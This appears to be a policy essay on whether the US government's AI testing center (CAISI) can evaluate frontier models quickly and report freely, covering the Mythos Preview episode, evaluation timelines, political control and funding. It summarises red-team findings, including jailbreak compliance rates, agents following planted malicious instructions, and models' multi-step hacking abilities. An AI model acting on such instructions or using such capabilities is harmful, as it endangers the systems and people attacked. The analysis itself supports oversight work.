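Pessimists can point to the spring of 2026 as an example of a government caught unprepared. In April, Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, and decided against a public release because of the model's hacking ability. According to CPO Magazine, the model quickly found software flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed for a decade or more. The same ability can be used to fix flaws or to break into systems.

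*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), adds that the model was unusually good at developing exploits, which are methods of using a flaw to break into a system, and could carry out multi-step attacks under controlled conditions. The office is responsible for warning others, but about three weeks into the episode it was passing on what Anthropic had chosen to reveal, partly by way of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

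Federal officials had heard for more than a year that models were approaching this level, but the Institute for Progress judges that they were largely unprepared. In the days after the release, the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies. The Treasury Department and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the testing center, according to The Information, whose report Reuters relayed in October.

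On April 21, Axios reported that CISA did not have access to Mythos, although some other agencies were already using it. CISA helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services from hackers, so it had an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos to scan software from as early as April into June, despite a federal ban on Anthropic's products.

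CISA was also short of people who could have used the model. The agency had been through deep cuts and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). By late May, its acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. Defense One (2026) reported in June that agency access was still only "imminent" the week before, more than a month after the first reports that CISA lacked it. Federal technology leaders complained privately that Cairncross's office hadn't properly explained how to use the model to look for vulnerabilities.

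The pace of AI explains only part of this. The National Security Agency apparently had the model working within weeks, so a public agency can move quickly when it has skilled staff and a clear use for a tool. CISA's trouble came more from Anthropic's choice of partners and the government's staff cuts. The ban on Anthropic's products may also have made other agencies hesitate.

More testing wouldn't have solved those problems. Someone needed to decide beforehand which agencies would get a restricted model first, who would show them how to use it, and who would call the banks. This planning costs little, and officials can do it without knowing which company will release the next one.

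### Monitoring instead of regulating

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark accept that traditional governance struggles to keep pace with AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they propose that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials would then have current information when making decisions, and could notice a dangerous new ability early. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would monitor.

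Monitoring is cheaper than regulating because monitors don't have to license products, hold hearings or defend their decisions in court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees users of nuclear material as well as fewer than 100 power reactors, costs more than $900 million a year. That is over ten times the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped testing center. Monitors can also change what they measure without a new law, so the pacing problem affects them less than it affects a regulator.

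Optimists also expect AI to do more of the testing. The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack already relied on AI models for much of their reading. Models could also write first drafts of new test problems, set up dummy networks and look for mistakes in the scoring. As models improve, a team of the same size could do more work each year.

That help has limits. AI summaries can miss deception, as one did in that investigation, so people still have to check a sample by hand. The computing is also expensive, and developers can use the same tools to build new models faster, which leaves evaluators with more to test.

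### The center's published evaluations

The center's public reports show how quickly it can work. Since it became CAISI in 2025, it has published individual evaluation reports only on Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

| Model | Released | Center's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, with two older DeepSeek models | August 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About six weeks |
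| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | May 1, 2026 | Within a month of testing |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | After the weights came out in late August | At least two weeks |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security as much as ability. Evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a phrasing meant to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Even six weeks late,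 that information could help a company choosing a cheap model for customer service.

CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was China's most capable model at release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi was heavily censored in Chinese, though much less so in English. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. The evaluators had to wait a month to make that comparison, so some of the delay was useful in this case.

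CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best example of what a public tester adds. DeepSeek's own results showed the model performing level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results and kept some of them private. On CAISI's hacking test, V4 Pro solved 32 percent of the problems, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

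The center combines tests like these using item response theory, a method from school exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The center converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

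This method also helps the center keep up. If enough models have been run on both an old test and a new one, the center can drop the old test and still compare new models with earlier ones.

### How long the tests last

The center's results don't support the Institute for Progress's expectation that tests will run for many years. In the December 2025 report, scores on a set of competition math problems ranged from 58 to 92 percent. By May 2026, all four models in the comparison scored at least 90 percent, including the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini, so the scores no longer separated strong models from weaker ones.

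Hacking tests changed even faster. The center reported results from two public tests in December, a larger one of its own in May, and two others in July. It didn't say it changed tests because the old ones had worn out, and Kimi K3's hosting setup limited which tests evaluators could run in July. Some tests last longer. The center used the same coding problems in December and May, and the best score was still only 81 percent. The center also doesn't have to build every replacement itself, since Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, one of the July tests.

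CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, shared the work on the Kimi K3 report, which took only a week. They published the warning, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, when people couldn't yet download and modify the model.

Evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also tried to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from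 attempting either task.

Because it was produced quickly, the report covered only hacking, and the overall hacking score rested on those 41 flaws, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. The simulated network also had no one defending it, which makes the single success less alarming. UK AISI planned to run more of its own tests once the weights were public. Publishing a quick, narrow report before a fuller one is a sensible way to handle a model that will soon be free to download.

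Evaluators took longer to produce the fuller report on GLM-5.2, finishing their assessment in 22 days and publishing a summary nine days later. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, but Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before the summary appeared. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, gave the first public warning about the model. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks would have been long enough for a test like the one on Kimi K3. But NIST's summary of its report on GLM-5.3 mentions that the weights are public, so the center published the report after anyone could download the model.

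ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November, but the center has since released draft guidance. Publication delays are an imperfect measure of how quickly the center works, because it may share results privately much sooner. Most of its evaluations are unpublished, and the public can't tell how quickly those reached anyone who could act on them.

Guidance takes longer than testing. The center took up to four months after the Hugging Face attack to publish practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Its draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), came out on November 24. The final version can't appear until the comment period ends in late February, about ten months after Mythos Preview. That delay matters less than a late test result, because evaluators can start using the draft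 immediately.

### Where Congress gets its advice

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own technical staff, to study new technologies for members of both parties. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for cuts, stopped funding it. The office then had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million, or between $45 million and $50 million in today's money.

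Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so an appropriation would be enough to reopen it. The office's closure should worry supporters of the testing center, because even if a bill such as H.R. 9363 wrote the center into law, Congress could still end its work by leaving it out of one spending bill.

The former Office of Technology Assessment would have struggled to keep pace with AI. Its major studies often took more than a year, and members of Congress complained that some arrived after the relevant vote. The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of its role and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, while the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. Neither tests frontier models. Congress needs people who can read an evaluation, notice what it leaves out, and explain it to a committee before a vote. That work takes far fewer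 specialists than testing does.

On November 19, 2026, House members George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican) and Don Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly to brief members. It also wants to help members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI.

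Whitesides thinks most other House groups focus on educating members or writing bills within one party. He wants the caucus to be "a conduit" for getting workable bills to the House floor, according to a Politico interview cited in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). A caucus can arrange a briefing within days, which the Office of Technology Assessment was not built to do. But House caucuses have no budget of their own, so the work falls to members' office staff, who also cover many other subjects. If developers do most of the briefing after an incident, members will hear the same careful accounts that the Institute for Progress complains about.

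### What counts as keeping up

Pessimists and optimists expect different things from a public agency. Pessimists are right if keeping up means knowing as much about a model as its developer does, because the developer watches the model throughout its training, while evaluators may have access to it for 30 days or less. They are also right if it means having new laws in force before each dangerous ability appears. Optimists can be right only if it means something more modest, such as measuring the most dangerous abilities early enough for someone to act.

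When a restricted American model gains a dangerous ability, the government has to prepare before a comparable model is free to download, because after that no company can control who uses it. The center's findings give a rough idea of how soon that happens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models overall, while GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a model only four months older.

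A test that takes one to six weeks leaves time to warn banks and power companies and let them fix the flaws a model can find. A regular budget increase usually takes longer than four to eight months, and so would most of the SAFE AI Act. The government can therefore meet this deadline only if it already has evaluators, tests and access agreements when the model appears. Emergency money approved after a model like Mythos Preview appears would probably pay for evaluators who arrive in time for the next one.

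The actual time may be shorter than four to eight months. The gap could shrink, and anyone who stole an American model's weights would close it at once. A developer may also use a new model internally long before evaluators see it.

If the center regularly measured new frontier models before their release and agencies such as CISA used the results to prepare, pessimists would have to reconsider. Optimists would have to do so if tests kept becoming obsolete faster than the center could replace them, or if it kept reporting findings after a model's weights were public, as it did with GLM-5.3.

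## Whether the testing center can report freely

Even if a test finishes in time, it helps only the people who learn the result. In its 2027 request, NIST assumes that more money will produce more public reports on frontier models, rising to twelve a year from 2029. But in June 2026 White House officials told the center to pause such reports, and a larger budget would not stop them from doing so again.

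### Who runs the center and what it publishes

On November 8, the Associated Press published the fullest account of the center's position, and ABC News carried it. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the article, the center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

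The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, and its statement instead cited the new Super Intelligence Force and the report on AI risk that the President had commissioned. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies, though the article gives no example of officials changing a finding. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

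A month earlier, in October, a White House official had told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The plan was for three senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. This is probably the arrangement that the former officials described.

The center's leadership had been unsettled since the change of administration. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, while NIST's newest employees were expecting layoffs. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute's employees had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris.

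The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he lost the position in April 2026. Accounts differ on how this happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic.

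When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press found that the center still had only an acting director. The acting director, Arvind Raman, became head of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned and also runs the rest of the agency.

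In June, Cairncross and other officials told the testing center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the President's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The center was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. It still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, a third later, and draft guidance in November.

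The center's silence is mostly about American models, and it began before June. In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the center has published nothing similar since it became CAISI. It now reveals less about American models even when it uses them for comparison. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro named GPT-5.5 and gave its score, but in July CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The center's report on GLM-5.2 the same month did name American models, but only ones at least five months old.

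The center has also become less open about Chinese models in one respect. The administration's AI Action Plan told it to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that the latest evaluations left out both topics. The Kimi K3 assessment may have left them out because it was preliminary and covered only hacking. Khanna also asked why the center had taken down documents about its testing agreements with developers.

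### The case for White House direction

A center inside NIST can discover that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't order another agency to prepare for it. The President's staff can settle which agencies get a restricted model first, and they could have arranged access to Claude Mythos for CISA much sooner. They can also bring in the intelligence agencies. If analysts know that a foreign hacking group is looking for a way into power companies, evaluators can test whether a new model would help the group get in.

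The center's role in the June export controls supports this argument. It appears to have tested the Anthropic models days before Commerce restricted them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. But *Transformer* reports that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Evaluators who could speak directly to those officials might have had more influence.

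Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. That is a good reason to withhold the commands a model used, or a result that reveals what the government knows about nuclear weapons. It is a weaker reason to withhold an overall score. The center has published scores on hacking tests, including Kimi K3's in July, without giving attackers instructions.

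Britain's example suggests that evaluators can be close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still reports on named American models. According to *Transformer*, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their summer models list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American center.

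### The case against it

If the center reports mainly on Chinese models, customers can't compare the risks of those models with the risks of the newest American ones. Foreign governments may also dismiss accurate findings as advertising for American companies. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 to let the center publish again where possible. In the letter, released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share its classified assessments with developers and researchers. Developers might therefore not learn what the government had found in their models.

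White House control also makes it easier for politics to affect how the government treats particular companies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Its concerns may have been sound, but without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or on a well-connected company's complaint.

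The opposite problem, a company with too much influence over its tester, arose in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement with the institute while DOGE, the cost-cutting effort Musk led, was threatening the institute's future. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits the institute's survival partly to resistance in Congress and support from the industry. No public evidence shows that this affected a test, but evaluators would have had reason to worry about giving a bad report to a company whose owner could help eliminate their jobs.

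The June controls also gave developers a reason to be wary. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours. Commerce took 18 days to lift the controls fully. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained that the government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak. They asked how companies could rebut such a finding and how the government would treat developers with comparable models consistently.

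The center gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A developer that expects a bad result to cause a sudden shutdown may offer evaluators less time or a more restricted version. So far there is little public sign of this. OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June, before the controls, and by August was still asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. But developers could reduce what they share without announcing it.

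### What a law could protect

H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0, would give the center a firmer position inside the government. The committee's June 16 text of the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would include the center's director in every White House process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would help evaluators reach the officials who make decisions, but they wouldn't stop those officials from telling the center what to publish. The center's legal basis would also expire after five years.

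The bill would require the center to publish its standards and guidelines, but publishing evaluations would be optional. The director "may" release them, so a director under pressure could choose not to. The bill would also bar the center from publishing information that a developer had provided unless the developer agreed. It doesn't make clear whether that covers a score from testing an unreleased model. If it does, a company could block the center from publishing a bad result.

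Congress could instead require a public summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker. A similar law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2007 to post its reviewers' files within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. A deadline would make suppression easier to notice, because people would know when to expect a report.

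A duty to report to Congress would help with results too sensitive to publish. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to two committees on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI abilities that could affect national security. But the report wouldn't have to cover individual models, and it would come from the Commerce Secretary. A stronger rule would have the director send each evaluation to the committees and the White House on the same day, with a classified version if necessary. Federal employees already have a legal right to give information to Congress, but using it depends on someone being willing to risk their career.

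Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have private auditors report to the center and let state attorneys general choose to receive the same reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The President can't fire state attorneys general, but they would get only the auditors' reports, so the center could still keep its own test results private.

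Neither H.R. 9363 nor the summary of that draft sets a fixed term for the director, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. A fixed term alone would offer little protection. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after her agency published weak job figures. To prevent a similar firing, Congress would have to allow removal only for a cause such as neglect or misconduct.

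The Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect officials from being fired. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that the President must be able to remove the single head of a powerful consumer finance agency at will. In 2025, it let President Trump keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their firings, although the law restricted their removal. But the Court has accepted limits on removing some lower officials since *United States v. Perkins* (1886), and *Seila Law* left room for such limits when those officials have narrow duties and don't make policy.

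A director who works under the Commerce Secretary and only tests models and publishes results might fit that exception. A director who could also block models or license auditors would have a weaker case. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the director those powers and protecting the director from removal. The Court has been moving toward broader presidential control, so even a director with narrow duties could lose that protection in a legal challenge.

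Moving the center to another department would do less to free its reporting than it seems, because the President directs Commerce and all the other departments under discussion. The center is already formally outside the White House, and that didn't prevent the informal reporting. H.R. 9363 would let Commerce study whether to make the center a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, *Transformer* reports.

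Congress could put a second testing team in the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the President. That team could publish what it liked, but it would have to negotiate its own access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also make the public less dependent on one federal office.

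### How the source of money affects influence

With an ordinary appropriation, the White House can punish the center for an unwelcome report by requesting less money, and Congress can do so by providing less. A company that wants the center punished has to lobby one or the other. Appropriators can also attach conditions, such as requiring a public summary of every evaluation the money pays for, without waiting for a separate law on the center.

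Fees from developers would weaken politicians' control through the yearly budget, but they could give companies more influence. The best-known precedent is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which Congress passed after years of complaints that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It also pays a yearly fee for each drug it sells. These fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug program.

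Drug companies influence the FDA mainly by negotiating how it will work. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the companies agree on performance goals. One goal is to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within about ten months of accepting them for review. The current fees run through September 2027.

The fees did speed up reviews. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the possible harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life lost.

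The deadlines may have harmed drug safety, however. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some of it but stood by the finding. If they are right, reviewers under time pressure missed problems they would otherwise have caught.

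AI evaluators could face the same pressure. If developers agreed to pay fees in return for a promise to finish 90 percent of evaluations within 30 days, a team that was running late might skimp on elicitation. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fees itself and letting the center set its own test schedule.

The precedent has other limits. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, so it benefits from fees that keep the FDA well staffed. AI developers would have the same reason to support fees only if Congress required approval for each release, as Schiff's MONITOR Act would. The FDA also collects from hundreds of companies, while the center would depend on about five. Congress lets the FDA collect drug fees only if the agency's regular funding stays above a set level, and the center would need a similar rule to keep appropriators from replacing public money with fees.

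Fees also wouldn't have prevented the June pause, because Cairncross and other officials could instruct the center to stop its reports without cutting its budget.

Private gifts would probably give funders the most influence, because a donor can choose the project and stop giving at any time. Alcohol companies pledged about two-thirds of the money for a $100 million National Institutes of Health trial on the health effects of moderate drinking, through the agency's foundation. The agency ended the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that its staff had courted the industry and that the study's design favored a finding that moderate drinking was healthy. A foundation for NIST could face similar pressure if AI companies paid for particular tests.

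Free computing and model access are gifts too, even if they don't appear in the center's budget. The center could limit their influence by publishing what each company provides and keeping enough of its own money to finish a test if a company withdraws support.
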